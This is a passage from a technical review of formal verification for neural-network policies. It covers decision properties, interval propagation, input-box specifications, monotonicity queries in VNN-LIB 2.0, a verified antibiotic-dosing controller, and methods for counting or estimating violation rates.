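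Other requirements are about groups of actions. Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli (2021), in *Benchmarking Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning in Aquatic Navigation*, trained a small boat with seven actions: three left turns, three right turns and straight ahead. Near an obstacle on its left, the boat must go straight or turn right. It breaks this rule when one of the left turns scores at least as high as all four permitted actions, so checking the rule takes three queries, one for each left turn. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (2026) also uses one case per chosen action, because existing verifiers work most naturally when the query fixes the chosen action.

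The meaning of a formula also depends on which output stands for which action. The boat's rule requires the scores y₄, y₅ and y₆ to be lower than the other four. The paper labels these three outputs as the left turns where it defines the rules, but as the right turns in an earlier part. With the earlier labeling, the same formula would forbid the boat from turning away from the obstacle.

### Overlapping output ranges

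One way to prove a decision property is to compute a range for each score and compare the ranges. If yᵢ lies in [a, b], yⱼ lies in [c, d] and b < c, then yᵢ < yⱼ everywhere in the box. But this test can fail when the property is true, even with perfectly exact ranges. Take a single input x in [0, 1] and two scores:

y₀ = x + 0.5, y₁ = x

Here y₀ is always 0.5 higher than y₁. The range of y₀ is [0.5, 1.5] and the range of y₁ is [0, 1], so the ranges overlap and the test fails. Both ranges are exact, so the failure is not due to overestimation. It happens because a range gives the values a score takes but not the inputs at which it takes them. For example, y₁ reaches 1 only at x = 1, where y₀ is 1.5.

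Smaller boxes help once they are small enough:

| Slice of x | Range of y₁ | Range of y₀ | Highest y₁ < lowest y₀? |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1/2] | [0, 0.5] | [0.5, 1] | No, they are equal |
| [1/2, 1] | [0.5, 1] | [1, 1.5] | No, they are equal |
| [0, 1/3] | [0, 0.33] | [0.5, 0.83] | Yes |
| [1/3, 2/3] | [0.33, 0.67] | [0.83, 1.17] | Yes |
| [2/3, 1] | [0.67, 1] | [1.17, 1.5] | Yes |

A slice passes the test only if it is narrower than 0.5, the gap between the scores. If the gap were 0.01, the proof would need 101 slices, and the number grows quickly with more inputs. Suppose y₁ is the sum of five inputs and y₀ is the same sum plus 0.01. Each side of a box must then be shorter than 0.002, which takes 501 slices per input, or about 3 × 10¹³ boxes.

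Adding an output for the difference between y₀ and y₁ avoids these problems. In the first example, d = y₀ − y₁ equals (x + 0.5) − x = 0.5 for every x, so the range of d is enough to show that y₀ is always greater than y₁.

The subtraction has to take place inside the network. Subtracting one finished range from the other gives [0.5 − 1, 1.5 − 0] = [−0.5, 1.5], which proves nothing. Suppose instead that the last layer computes the scores from hidden values h as y₀ = w₀·h + b₀ and y₁ = w₁·h + b₁. The new output is then

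d = (w₀ − w₁)·h + (b₀ − b₁)

and whatever the two scores have in common cancels before the verifier computes any range. In a trained network the cancellation is only partial, so the computed range of d may still be too wide. With interval propagation, though, it is never wider than the range obtained by subtracting afterwards.

### Whether the standard form can express decisions

As with local robustness, the added output turns the decision property y₀ > y₁ into a rule in standard form, with d in (0, ∞). An "always" rule becomes one such rule for each competing action. For "never A", the added output is the largest of the differences yᵢ − y_A, and the rule requires it to be positive. ReLU neurons can compute this maximum too, since several copies of Bollig's three-neuron network, which returns the larger of two numbers, can find the largest of any number of differences.

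*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) nevertheless states that the usual definition of safety properties does not allow the verification of policies. Corsi and colleagues, whose work it summarizes, make a weaker claim. They accept that the standard form can be adapted to simple decision properties, but object that this requires modifying the network by hand and slows verification. Corsi's thesis gives a general method, which is to add a layer whose outputs are all at least 0 exactly when the property holds.

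Verifiers could also compare scores by 2017, and nine of the ten ACAS Xu properties from that year use such comparisons. The general form of Liu and colleagues can express rules that require action A and rules that forbid it. The outputs for which A scores highest form a polytope, and "never A" permits only the outputs outside it. Roy and colleagues print a sample VNN-LIB 1.0 query that ends with the comparison `(<= Y0 Y1)`. Marzari and colleagues state that off-the-shelf verifiers can check rankings of actions without a model of the environment.

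The claim is therefore wrong about what the standard form can express, but a tool that reports only the range of each output needs either many splits or a modified network to settle a decision property. It loses precision if it compares the ranges afterwards. Modifying networks by hand is tedious and easy to get wrong, although software can do some of this work. For example, *DNNV* (2021) presents a framework that automatically reduces richer properties to ones a given verifier can handle.

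### How ProVe splits the box

Corsi and his co-authors chose to split the box. Their 2020 tool estimated the range of each score in a small box by running the network on sampled points, which is fast but can miss the extremes. In one test, the tool estimated the width of an output's range as 0.0063 from 20 samples, compared with 0.0091 from ten million samples. Neurify, a formal verifier, computed a width of 11. That is over a thousand times too large, but Neurify's range is safe to rely on because it contains every value the output can take. A sampled range can be too narrow and make a false property look true, which is why the method is only "semi-formal".

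ProVe, their tool from 2021, uses interval propagation instead, so its ranges contain every score the network can produce in the small box. Given a network, a box, a decision property and a smallest step ε, it works as follows:

1. Cut every undecided box in two along one of the inputs.
2. Propagate each half through the network to get a range for each score.
3. If the ranges prove the property for a half, file that half as safe. If they prove the opposite, file it as violating.
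4. If the ranges overlap, return the half to step 1.

Most verifiers stop at the first counterexample. ProVe continues until it has classified the whole box, because it also reports the violation rate, the share of the box on which the property fails.

The halves are independent, so a graphics processor can handle many at once. Corsi and colleagues accepted the wide ranges of plain interval propagation because they considered the tighter methods hard to run in parallel. The order of the cuts also affects memory use. In a small CartPole test in Corsi's thesis, always cutting the widest interval reduced the memory needed after 21 rounds by more than 90% compared with the worst case.

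Without a smallest step, the process might never end. If y₀ = x and y₁ = 0.5, the scores cross at x = 0.5, and their ranges overlap on any box around that point, however small. ProVe therefore treats inputs as multiples of ε. When the middle of an interval falls between two multiples, one half ends at the multiple below and the other begins at the multiple above, and the tool doesn't check the values in between.

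ProVe's guarantee covers inputs only up to precision ε, so a violation could lie in a gap between values at that precision, even though the thesis describes the tool as sound. For the TurtleBot3, ε was the precision of its lidar, the laser scanner that measures distances, and a gap is harmless if no reading can fall into it. Aircraft speeds and angles vary continuously, so the gaps could matter there. A smaller ε narrows the gaps but increases the number of boxes, which in the worst case is (1/ε)ⁿ for n inputs, or 10¹⁰ for five inputs and ε = 0.01.

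On 15 ACAS Xu properties, ProVe needed about 1,163 seconds in total and Neurify about 25,527, or 22 times as long. Most of the difference comes from property 2, which took Neurify 19,352 seconds and ProVe 340. Without that property the ratio is 7.5, and the median speed-up is 4.3. ProVe was slower on properties 4, 6 and 11, and marginally slower on 12. On property 11, ProVe took 5.8 seconds and Neurify 0.5. Corsi and colleagues attribute such cases to the time needed to load data onto the graphics processor.

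The comparison thus measures parallel hardware as much as the method, and ProVe also had the easier task of checking a grid. Verifiers have become much faster since 2021. In the 2025 results from Kaulen and colleagues, several tools solve many of the ACAS Xu instances in under 20 seconds each.

### Outputs that are commands

Some policy networks output the command itself, such as a speed or a steering angle, rather than a score for each action, so an interval on one output directly constrains behavior. *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car's cruise control. The inputs are the car's speed, its speed relative to the car in front and the distance between the two, and the single output is an acceleration. Whenever the inputs lie in [0, 50], [−50, 50] and [0, 150] respectively,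 the acceleration must lie in [−3, 1].

Comparisons can still be useful, but they have a different meaning. Marchesini and colleagues trained a second version of their boat whose network sets the power of the left and right motors. Near an obstacle on the left, the rule is

y_left − y_right > k

because the boat turns right when the left motor is stronger. If the outputs were scores, any positive difference would decide the choice. Here the difference determines how sharply the boat turns, so k has to be large enough for the boat to avoid the obstacle.

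### Policies that sample their action

Other policies choose an action at random, using probabilities that the network outputs. Comparing scores then shows which action is more likely, but not which one the agent will take. Suppose a forbidden action has a probability of 0.3 and the other two have 0.4 and 0.3. The "never" rule holds because another action scores higher, but the agent still takes the forbidden action in about three out of ten decisions.

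In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction*, Pore, Corsi and colleagues (2021) applied decision properties to a simulated surgical robot that must keep its instrument within a safe workspace. They write that the agent selects the highest-scoring action "with some stochasticity". Their results therefore describe the action the robot is most likely to take, and a random choice could still move the instrument out of the workspace.

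The simplest remedy is to remove the randomness after training. Mazouni and colleagues treat the policy as always taking the most probable action, as does *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*. A proof that relies on this assumption applies to the deployed agent only if the agent chooses actions that way.

If the agent has to keep sampling, the rule can demand a margin. Many networks convert scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes the probability of each action proportional to e raised to its score. If action j outscores the forbidden action i by at least m, then

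P(i) ≤ 1/(1 + eᵐ)

no matter how many other actions there are. A margin of 13.9 keeps the probability below one in a million. Written as yⱼ − yᵢ ∈ [13.9, ∞), this is again a rule in standard form on a difference output. No finite margin brings the probability to zero, so for a softmax policy that samples, "never" can only mean "very rarely".

Some verifiers report a different kind of probability. For example, PT-LiRPA (Marzari et al.) bounds the probability of an unsafe action when the input is uncertain within a region. That probability can be zero if the network always gives a safe action the highest score, even if the agent samples its actions and sometimes takes an unsafe one.

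Sampling also weakens interval rules on commands. If the cruise control drew its acceleration from a normal distribution centered on the network's output, an output of exactly 1 would satisfy the rule, but half of the accelerations drawn would exceed the limit. Clipping the final command to the range from −3 to 1 would enforce the limits whatever the network computed, so nobody would need to verify the network for that purpose.

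## Which situations a box of inputs can describe

Interval rules and decision properties put different requirements on the outputs, but both apply to a box of inputs. A proof is useful only if that box matches the situations its author meant to cover. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) notes that most of the literature confines the inputs to a box but allows linear constraints on the outputs. It is therefore easier to write a specification that compares two outputs than one that compares two inputs.

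### Inputs that depend on each other

Suppose a robot measures its speed, from 0 to 1 meter per second, and its distance to the obstacle ahead, from 0 to 1 meter. If it keeps going at the same speed, it reaches the obstacle within one second if and only if the distance in meters is at most the speed in meters per second. On a graph with speed on the horizontal axis and distance on the vertical axis, the situations where it reaches the obstacle in that time fill the triangle below the diagonal, which is half of the square of possible measurements.

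The smallest box that contains the triangle is the whole square, so half of that box lies outside the triangle. A box that stays inside the triangle can cover at most the speeds in [a, 1] and the distances in [0, a], for some a between 0 and 1. Its area is then a(1 − a), which is largest at a = 1/2, where it equals 1/4, or half the area of the triangle.

Several boxes inside the triangle form a staircase, and n of them leave at least n + 1 small triangles uncovered along the diagonal. If these have widths w₁, …, wₙ₊₁, which add up to 1, their total area is

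(w₁² + … + wₙ₊₁²)/2

The area that n boxes miss is smallest when all the widths are equal, and is then 1/(n + 1) of the triangle of relevant situations. Nine boxes therefore miss at least 10% of these situations, and 99 boxes miss at least 1%. The single linear inequality "distance − speed ≤ 0" describes the triangle exactly.

The mismatch can be much larger with more inputs. If five readings always rise from left to right, the possible inputs fill only 1/120 of the smallest box around them. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) gives the example of a network that takes DNA sequences as input. Each position holds one of four letters, which can be encoded as four numbers that add up to 1. A box would let all four numbers be 1 at once, as if the position held every letter.

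### Irrelevant counterexamples and missing cases

A box that covers more than the intended situations is safe, but it can make a good network fail the check. If the rule holds on the whole box, it also holds in every intended situation inside it. If the rule fails somewhere in the box, the counterexample may lie outside the intended situations, and may even be an input that cannot occur. For example, when two sensors measure the same distance, a box can still include inputs where one reads 0.1 and the other 0.9.

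The competition's benchmarks contain such boxes. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark in which a network plans the operation of a power grid, and its proposers acknowledge that the load changes they allow do not exactly match physical laws. In the indoor-robot benchmark, the camera moves along one axis or turns about one, so the real images form a curve. The specification takes the lowest and highest value of each pixel along that curve. This gives a box with 5,376 dimensions, and most images in it do not correspond to any camera position.

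If a box is too small, a proof over it leaves out situations that matter. The best single box inside the triangle requires a speed of at least 0.5 meters per second, so it omits a robot that is moving at 0.4 meters per second, 0.1 meters from an obstacle, and will hit it in a quarter of a second. An engineer who shrinks a box to remove an impossible counterexample may also leave out cases like this one.

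Linear constraints on the inputs avoid both errors when the true boundary is straight, and many verification methods can handle them. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* points out that many propagation algorithms work on any polytope, because computing the bounds remains a linear program. The method in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (2023) starts from the smallest box around the polytope and adds the polytope's constraints back at each step.

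Sources disagree on whether VNN-LIB 1.0 allows such constraints. Roy and colleagues write that version 2.0 has the same arithmetic operations as 1.0, but Ladner and colleagues list linear arithmetic constraints among the features 1.0 lacked. Version 1.0 had no formal syntax that could settle the question.

A user whose tool accepts only boxes can move the comparison to the output side by adding an output t = speed − distance, which the network computes directly from its inputs. The tool then searches the whole square for an input with t ≥ 0 and an unsafe decision. A benchmark for aircraft taxiing uses a similar method. Its output limit depends on the inputs, so its network has an added connection that carries the inputs through to the output layer.

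### Situations with no description in pixels

Intervals on pixel values cannot describe the situation "a pedestrian is ahead". Almost any pixel can be light or dark whether or not a pedestrian is there, so a box that contains every image of a pedestrian contains practically every image. A linear inequality does not help either. A small box around one photograph is easy to define, but it contains only slightly altered versions of that photograph.

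One approach is to define the set with a generative model, a network that produces images. Sydney Katz and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, studied a controller that steers an aircraft along a runway using an 8 × 16 pixel camera image. They trained a generator that turns four numbers into a runway image. Two are the aircraft's sideways position and heading error, and the other two represent remaining variation, such as how visible the centerline is. Joining the generator to the controller gives one network with four inputs instead of 128, so a range of positions and headings is again a box of inputs.

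The proof covers only the images that the generator can produce. The generator was trained on 10,000 flight simulator images of the same 200-meter stretch of runway, so it had no examples of other airports. Even the training images are probably outside the verified set, because the generator is unlikely to reproduce any of them exactly. Sydney Katz and colleagues therefore propose measuring how far each training image is from the nearest image the generator can make. A small distance is reassuring, but it does not prove that the controller responds to the two images in the same way. One of the two simplified generators they tried also showed signs of mode collapse, in which a generator produces too narrow a range of images. A proof using that generator would cover fewer situations, and the verifier's result would not show this.

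*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) states that no established method exists for modeling the range of images a system may meet in the real world, and describes such generators as a substitute. *VeriFlow* (2024) restricts verification to typical inputs by using a flow model, a generative network that also estimates how probable each image is. In a test on handwritten digits, this method found odd-looking digits that the classifier labeled reasonably but with too much confidence. The paper describes these as more useful than the counterexamples found without the flow model. In safety work, however, the restriction can exclude unusual inputs that matter, such as an image of a pedestrian lying in the road.

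A specification can also use a second network to evaluate the image. In one competition benchmark, a generator draws a vehicle at a requested distance, another network estimates the distance from the picture, and the two values must nearly agree. If both networks make the same mistake, the property holds even though the vehicle is drawn at the wrong distance. Similarly, a rule for a car could begin "if the pedestrian detector's score is at least 0.9". The car could obey this rule and still hit every pedestrian the detector misses.

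A third approach is to write the rule with named concepts, such as "the conference room is occupied". Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that such specifications presuppose a labeling function, which determines which named statements are true in each state. A program that simulates a building already has this information. For a robot with a camera, the labeling function has to recognize an occupied room from pixels, so the original problem remains.

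### Where a threshold comes from

Even when the inputs are easy to interpret, someone has to choose the ends of the intervals. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a drone that measures the distance to obstacles in four directions. They want it to turn left if an obstacle is close on the right and the other directions are free:

if x₀ ∈ [0, 0.07] and x₁, x₂, x₃ ∈ (0.07, 1], then y₀ < y₁

The distances to the right and left, in meters, are x₀ and x₁, and the scores for turning right and left are y₀ and y₁. The threshold is 0.07 meters, which the example assumes was measured as the shortest distance at which the drone can still avoid a collision by turning away at top speed.

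No verifier checks whether that measurement is right, or whether it still applies in wind or with a low battery. Because speed is not an input, the rule also assumes that top speed is the worst case, which is a plausible claim about the drone rather than the network.

The threshold also seems to be in the wrong place. If 0.07 meters is the shortest distance at which turning away works, then at 0.05 meters and top speed it is too late to turn. The box therefore leaves out every distance, except 0.07 meters itself, at which the required turn would prevent a collision in the worst case. It should extend past 0.07 meters by at least the distance the drone can cover between two decisions. If that is 0.1 meters, the limit should be at least 0.17 meters.

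The rule also defines "free" loosely for the other directions, since an obstacle 0.08 meters to the left counts as no obstacle. This creates a conflict when the specification also includes the mirror-image rule for obstacles on the left. With 0.07 meters on the right and slightly more on the left, the drone must turn left, and with the two distances swapped, it must turn right. The outputs of a ReLU network change continuously, so both rules can hold only if the scores for left and right are exactly equal whenever both distances are 0.07. A trained network will almost never satisfy this, and a verifier will find a violation close to that point. Requiring more room before a direction counts as free removes the conflict, but then neither rule covers the situations in between.

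Some boxes are chosen for reasons unrelated to safety. In the power-grid benchmark, the size of the perturbation and the permitted violation were adjusted according to whether a simple search could easily find a counterexample. This is sensible for comparing verifiers, but a grid operator would not set the resulting thresholds as requirements.

### Whether a list of properties can be complete

A program can check whether a list of boxes covers every possible input, but a list that does so can still be incomplete, meaning that a network could satisfy it and be unsafe. Property 7 of ACAS Xu, for example, applies to the full range of all five inputs but only rules out strong turns. Proving that a list is complete requires a separate definition of safety and a model of what the actions do.

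Corsi and colleagues write that covering all possible violations can be hard, requires deep knowledge of the environment, and is sometimes infeasible, for instance in robotics. They estimate that a model that satisfied all the ACAS properties they used still had some collisions. They therefore use a few broad rules, such as never turning towards a nearby intruder, as an indicator of safety.

### Properties that compare two evaluations

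Some requirements concern how the output changes when the input changes. For example, if an obstacle is nearer and everything else is the same, a car should not brake less. This is monotonicity. For a network f with one output that should never fall as input i rises, the definition is:

for all x and x′ in the box, if xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ and xⱼ = x′ⱼ for every other input j, then f(x) ≤ f(x′)

It is a relational property, because it compares the outputs for two inputs. Two others are common:

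| Property | How the two inputs may differ | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Only in a protected attribute, such as sex | Same decision |
| Global robustness | By at most δ in each input | Outputs differ by at most ε |

Local robustness fixes one of the two inputs being compared in advance, whereas global robustness lets both vary. Any classifier that gives two different labels on a connected region has a boundary where a tiny change alters the label, so a workable definition of global robustness for classifiers has to make an exception for inputs near that boundary.

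No list of rules about single inputs can express monotonicity. Suppose every non-decreasing function from [0, 1] to [0, 1] satisfies such a list. Constant functions are non-decreasing, so the rules must allow every output in [0, 1] at every input. The function f(x) = 1 − x therefore also satisfies them, even though it is decreasing.

Running two copies of the network solves the problem. Let one copy receive x, let the other receive x with an amount δ added to input i, and subtract:

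g(x, δ) = f(x with δ added to xᵢ) − f(x)

The rule "if x lies in the box and δ ∈ [0, D], then g ∈ [0, ∞)" is in standard form for the combined network, which has one more input than f. If D is the full width of input i's interval, half of the combinations of xᵢ and δ put the second copy's input i outside the original range. The valid combinations fill a triangle, so a box that covers them again includes irrelevant cases.

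Interval propagation does not track what the copies have in common, just as with the difference between two scores. It therefore cannot prove the rule even for f(x) = x, where the difference is δ, whereas linear bounds prove it immediately.

*A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (2018) fixes one input at a time and requires every larger input to give a larger output. The network is monotone if this holds for every fixed input, but there are infinitely many inputs to check. Collins Aerospace's benchmark for remaining working life checks monotonicity only around selected test points, for shifts of 5% to 20%.

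### What VNN-LIB 2.0 adds

VNN-LIB 1.0 assumes a single network with one input and one output, each of which may be a list of numbers. Users who needed two copies had to merge them into one file first. Roy and colleagues object that a solver then cannot reuse what it learns about one copy for the other, and that the merged file is not the network that people deploy. Version 2.0 lets a query declare several networks. For a network with two inputs, the essential parts of a monotonicity query are:

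```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input A real [1,2])
  (declare-output B real [1,1]))
(declare-network f_copy
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input C real [1,2])
  (declare-output D real [1,1]))

(assert (<= A[0,0] C[0,0]))
(assert (== A[0,1] C[0,1]))
(assert (> B[0,0] D[0,0]))
```

The first two assertions relate the inputs of the copies, and the last describes a violation. A complete query would also give the version and each input's range. A query can use `isomorphic-to` instead of `equal-to` when two networks have the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining.

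Queries can also refer to values inside a network. If an engineer believes that a hidden value tracks whether a pedestrian is present, a precondition can use that value, but the proof then depends on the belief being correct.

Each variable has a number type. If the type is `float32`, a solver has to account for the rounding of 32-bit arithmetic. If it is `real`, the specification's author explicitly allows the solver to treat the network as an exact function, and accepts that the result may be wrong for the running program.

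Finally, version 2.0 precisely defines the mathematical meaning of each query, and the standard has been formalized in Agda, a program that checks proofs. This makes it possible to prove that a tool translates queries correctly. However, the ONNX format for the networks still has no formal definition. VNN-LIB 2.0 specifies what such a definition must provide but does not supply one.

Every benchmark in the regular track of the 2026 competition came in both version 1.0 and version 2.0. The extended track had four benchmarks that exist only in version 2.0, including 50 monotonicity instances for ACAS Xu networks. Ladner and colleagues report that tools could handle most of the version 2.0 files and used version 1.0 instead when a file contained an unsupported construct.

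### Specifications in the user's own terms

People describe an encounter between aircraft in feet and radians, but the ACAS Xu networks take rescaled numbers. If someone makes a mistake in the conversion, the verifier proves a different property from the one they intended. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, call this difference the embedding gap. CAISAR, an open-source program, lets users write the conversion into the specification. It then adds the conversion, along with any other arithmetic a verifier's format cannot express, to the network and sends the same property to several verifiers.

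Alberti and colleagues tested this on the ten ACAS Xu properties. The verifier PyRAT proved six of them in rescaled numbers but only two in physical units, because the added operations caused timeouts. Running the same property through several tools also exposed a fault in the Python version of Marabou, which, in physical units, reported counterexamples to three properties that should have none.

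CAISAR can also express properties that involve several networks, but the verifiers mostly timed out on them. In a test where one network's output became another's input, two verifiers timed out after an hour and the third reported a violation. Every verifier timed out on the property that two networks always give nearly equal outputs.

The specification language Vehicle also accepts rules in the user's own units. It exports the verified property to a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written by people, so users can combine that property with a mathematical model of the network's surroundings.

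### A controller for antibiotic doses

Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, used Vehicle for a network that chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin, which can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood is too high. The network has five inputs, and the specification gives each an interval:

| Input | Interval |
|---|---|
| Drug concentration, c | 0 to the safe limit C |
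| Temperature | 36.5 to 40 °C |
| White blood cells | 7,500 to 20,000 per microliter |
| Age | 18 to 89 years |
| Weight | 50 to 100 kg |

The output is a dose d. A single dose raises the concentration by at most K·d, where K is a constant for each patient, so the requirement is

c + K·d ≤ C

This is a box with a postcondition that depends on an input. No fixed interval for the dose would work, because a dose that is safe when c is zero may be dangerous when c is near the limit. Dividing the concentration range into ten equal intervals would produce a staircase of dose limits, as with the robot's speed and distance. Each limit would have to be safe at the upper end of its interval, so the network could not give any dose in the top interval.

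The verifier Marabou checks the requirement for a single decision, and a proof in the Rocq proof assistant extends it to any number of doses. Each new dose must be small enough to leave room under the limit for the drug already present. If the doses are far enough apart for the previous one to have peaked, the older drug can only decline, so the total stays within the limit. Rocq handles the exponential functions in the model, and Marabou checks only a linear constraint. Here the researchers proved that the network property is sufficient for a stated safety goal.

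That goal is narrower than safe treatment. A controller that gives almost no drug would satisfy it while leaving the infection untreated, and the study did not evaluate how well the network treats patients. The theorem's total also includes only the controller's doses, not any drug in the blood at the start, although the same argument could include it.

The model of the body also assumes that the body is a single compartment and that the drug is taken by mouth, but hospitals treat severe infections with vancomycin given into a vein, because the gut absorbs very little of it. In the simulation of 50 patients that produced the training data, the volume through which the drug spreads depends on age and weight. The verified property treats this volume as a separate constant, because linking it to age and weight would make the property nonlinear. The check for a given patient therefore covers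 weights that do not fit that patient's volume.

Rocq accepts the verifier's result as an axiom, so a bug in Marabou or Vehicle could invalidate the theorem. Sirman and colleagues acknowledge this and want Vehicle to export proofs that Rocq can check.

### The case for plain boxes

Even this study describes its patients with a box, which is easy to understand and check. A doctor can read "18 to 89 years" and object that it leaves out children, and anyone can check whether a patient is covered by comparing five numbers with their limits. By contrast, checking whether a photograph belongs to the set defined by a generator requires solving an optimization problem.

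Boxes are also more flexible than their use in robustness tests suggests. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) notes that a box can describe equal margins around a data point, different margins for each input, or a region that does not depend on any data point. Nearly every verifier accepts boxes, so users can compare results from several tools, which is much harder for properties on which most tools time out.

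These advantages are greatest when there are few inputs and each has a clear meaning. A box for a small color image has 6,144 limits, too many to read. For a controller with five measurements, an author can start with a box and add a linear constraint wherever two inputs clearly depend on each other. Readability makes mistakes easier to find, though it does not make a rule correct. The misplaced threshold in the drone example is visible because the whole rule fits on one line.

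## Measuring how much of the box violates the property

A box that describes a recognizable situation, such as "an obstacle is close on the left", is usually large because it must include every target position and every reading from the other sensors. Few trained networks satisfy a property at every point of such a box, so a verifier that stops at the first counterexample reports a violation for nearly every network. Corsi and colleagues argued in 2021 that these results help little in judging how safe each network is.

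Property 2 of ACAS Xu failed on 35 networks in 2017. A network gets this verdict whether it violates the property in one tiny region or across half the box, so the verdict doesn't help a developer choose between two failing networks or find out whether retraining has improved either of them.

### Violation rate and safe rate

The violation rate that ProVe reports is a ratio of volumes:

violation rate = volume of the violating inputs / volume of the box

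The safe rate is the share of the box on which the property holds. The safe rate and the violation rate add up to 100%, but a tool may stop before classifying the whole box. If it has shown that 3% of the box violates the property and 95% satisfies it, the violation rate lies between 3% and 5%.

The violation rate depends on the box as well as the network. Adding an equally large region where the network never breaks the rule halves the rate without changing the network's decisions. The rate also depends on how the input is represented. If a network breaks a rule at every distance below 0.1 meters and the box runs from 0 to 1 meter, the violation rate is 10%. If the network receives the square of the distance instead, the same situations make up 1% of the box. Violation rates are therefore most useful for comparing networks with the same inputs on the same box.

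In 2020, Corsi and colleagues averaged the violation rates when a task had several properties. With ten properties, an average of 1% can mean 1% on each, or 10% on one and zero on the rest.

A violation rate of zero does not quite prove that the property holds, because the property can still fail at single points, which have no volume. In the network that encodes a 3-SAT problem, the property z < m can fail only at corners of the box, so the violation rate is zero even when the property is false.

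### Exact counting

In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) turned the measurement into a counting problem. They round each input to a fixed number of decimals, so that the box contains finitely many inputs, and count those that violate the property. Their exact method uses a complete verifier to check whether any input in the box violates the property and whether any satisfies it. If none violates it, the box adds nothing to the count. If none satisfies it, every input in the box counts. Otherwise the method cuts the box in half and repeats the checks on each half.

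In their example, a small network with two inputs between 0 and 1 should never give a negative output. If each input is limited to two decimal places, there are 101 × 101 = 10,201 possible inputs. The output is negative for 8,951 of them, so the violation rate is 87.7%.

Most of the computation goes to boxes that cross the boundary between safe and violating inputs. Suppose the boundary is the diagonal of a square. Halving both sides k times gives 4ᵏ small squares, and 2ᵏ of them contain both safe and violating inputs. With five inputs and the boundary x₁ = x₂, 2⁴ᵏ boxes contain both, which is about 268 million after seven halvings of each input.

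Marzari and colleagues proved that the counting problem is #P-complete, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. The proof again uses 3-SAT. Each choice of true and false values that satisfies all the clauses corresponds to exactly one violating input, so a fast method for counting violations would also be a fast method for counting 3-SAT solutions.

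In experiments, the exact counter took between 196 and 234 minutes for networks with two inputs and 64 hidden neurons. With five inputs, it had not finished after 24 hours. *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing* (2023) speeds up the search with tighter linear bounds and graphics processors, but the problem remains #P-complete.

### CountingProVe

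The same paper introduced an approximate method, CountingProVe, which follows one random path through the cuts instead of exploring every branch. At each step it samples some violating inputs, cuts the box at their median along one input dimension, and keeps one of the two sides at random. After s cuts the remaining box is small enough for an exact count, and the method multiplies that count by 2ˢ.

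This estimate is right on average. A violating input has a 1/2 chance of remaining after each cut, wherever the cut falls, so the expected number left after s cuts is the total divided by 2ˢ. Cutting at the median keeps individual estimates close to the average, but a badly placed cut does not bias them.

To get a lower bound, CountingProVe divides each estimate by 2^β, where β is a small positive number. Markov's inequality states that a quantity that is never negative exceeds c times its average with probability at most 1/c. A reduced estimate is therefore above the true count with probability at most 2^(−β). The method repeats the procedure t times and keeps the smallest result, which is too high only if all t results are. The probability of that is at most

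2^(−βt)

With the paper's values, β = 0.02 and t = 350, this is 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%.

Running the method on the opposite property gives a lower bound on the safe rate, and therefore an upper bound on the violation rate. Marzari and colleagues' argument supports only about 98.4% confidence in the resulting interval, because either end can be wrong. They report at least 99%, the same confidence as for each end alone.

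For property 2 on the ACAS Xu network labeled 2.1, CountingProVe took 246 minutes and placed the violation rate between 0.45% and 5.01%. Plain random sampling gives a tighter estimate in far less time. In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues tested a million random inputs for the same network and property in 0.6 seconds and found that 99.25% were safe. That puts the violation rate at 0.75%, with a margin of error of about 0.02 percentage points at 99% confidence. The margin shrinks as the number of samples grows, and it does not widen for larger networks or networks with more input variables.

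Sampling is therefore the better choice for anyone who only needs the violation rate. However, it cannot prove that no violation exists, and it returns isolated points instead of the regions where the network fails.

### Finding the regions

Knowing where a policy fails lets developers collect more training data for those regions or override the policy there. ε-ProVe, the method from *Enumerating Safe Regions*, cuts the box as ProVe does, but tests 3,500 random inputs in each part instead of computing output ranges. It classifies a part as safe if all of these inputs satisfy the property, and as unsafe if all of them violate it. Otherwise it cuts the part again, until the parts reach a minimum width ε.

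If less than a fraction R of a part is safe, the chance that n random inputs from it are all safe is less than Rⁿ. With R = 0.995 and n = 3,500, this bound is about 2 in 100 million. ε-ProVe can therefore return up to 10,000 parts and still guarantee, with 99.9% confidence, that every part it calls safe is at least 99.5% safe.

The remaining 0.5% can matter. If 0.05% of the whole box violates the property, a random sample of 3,500 inputs contains no violations about 17% of the time, and ε-ProVe then reports the whole box as safe.

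A second guarantee concerns how much of the safe region the method finds. If the safe region consists of boxes at least kε wide in each of d inputs, ε-ProVe finds at least

((k − 2)/k)ᵈ

of it. For k = 10 and five inputs this is only 33%. The theorem also requires R to be greater than 1 − εᵈ, where every input runs from 0 to 1. Since the formula guarantees nothing unless k is at least 3, ε can be at most 1/3, and with five inputs R then has to exceed about 0.996. The experiments used 0.995, so this guarantee does not cover their ACAS Xu results. In practice the method still came close. On network 2.1 it found safe regions covering 97.47% of the box in 27 seconds, compared with the 99.25% from sampling.

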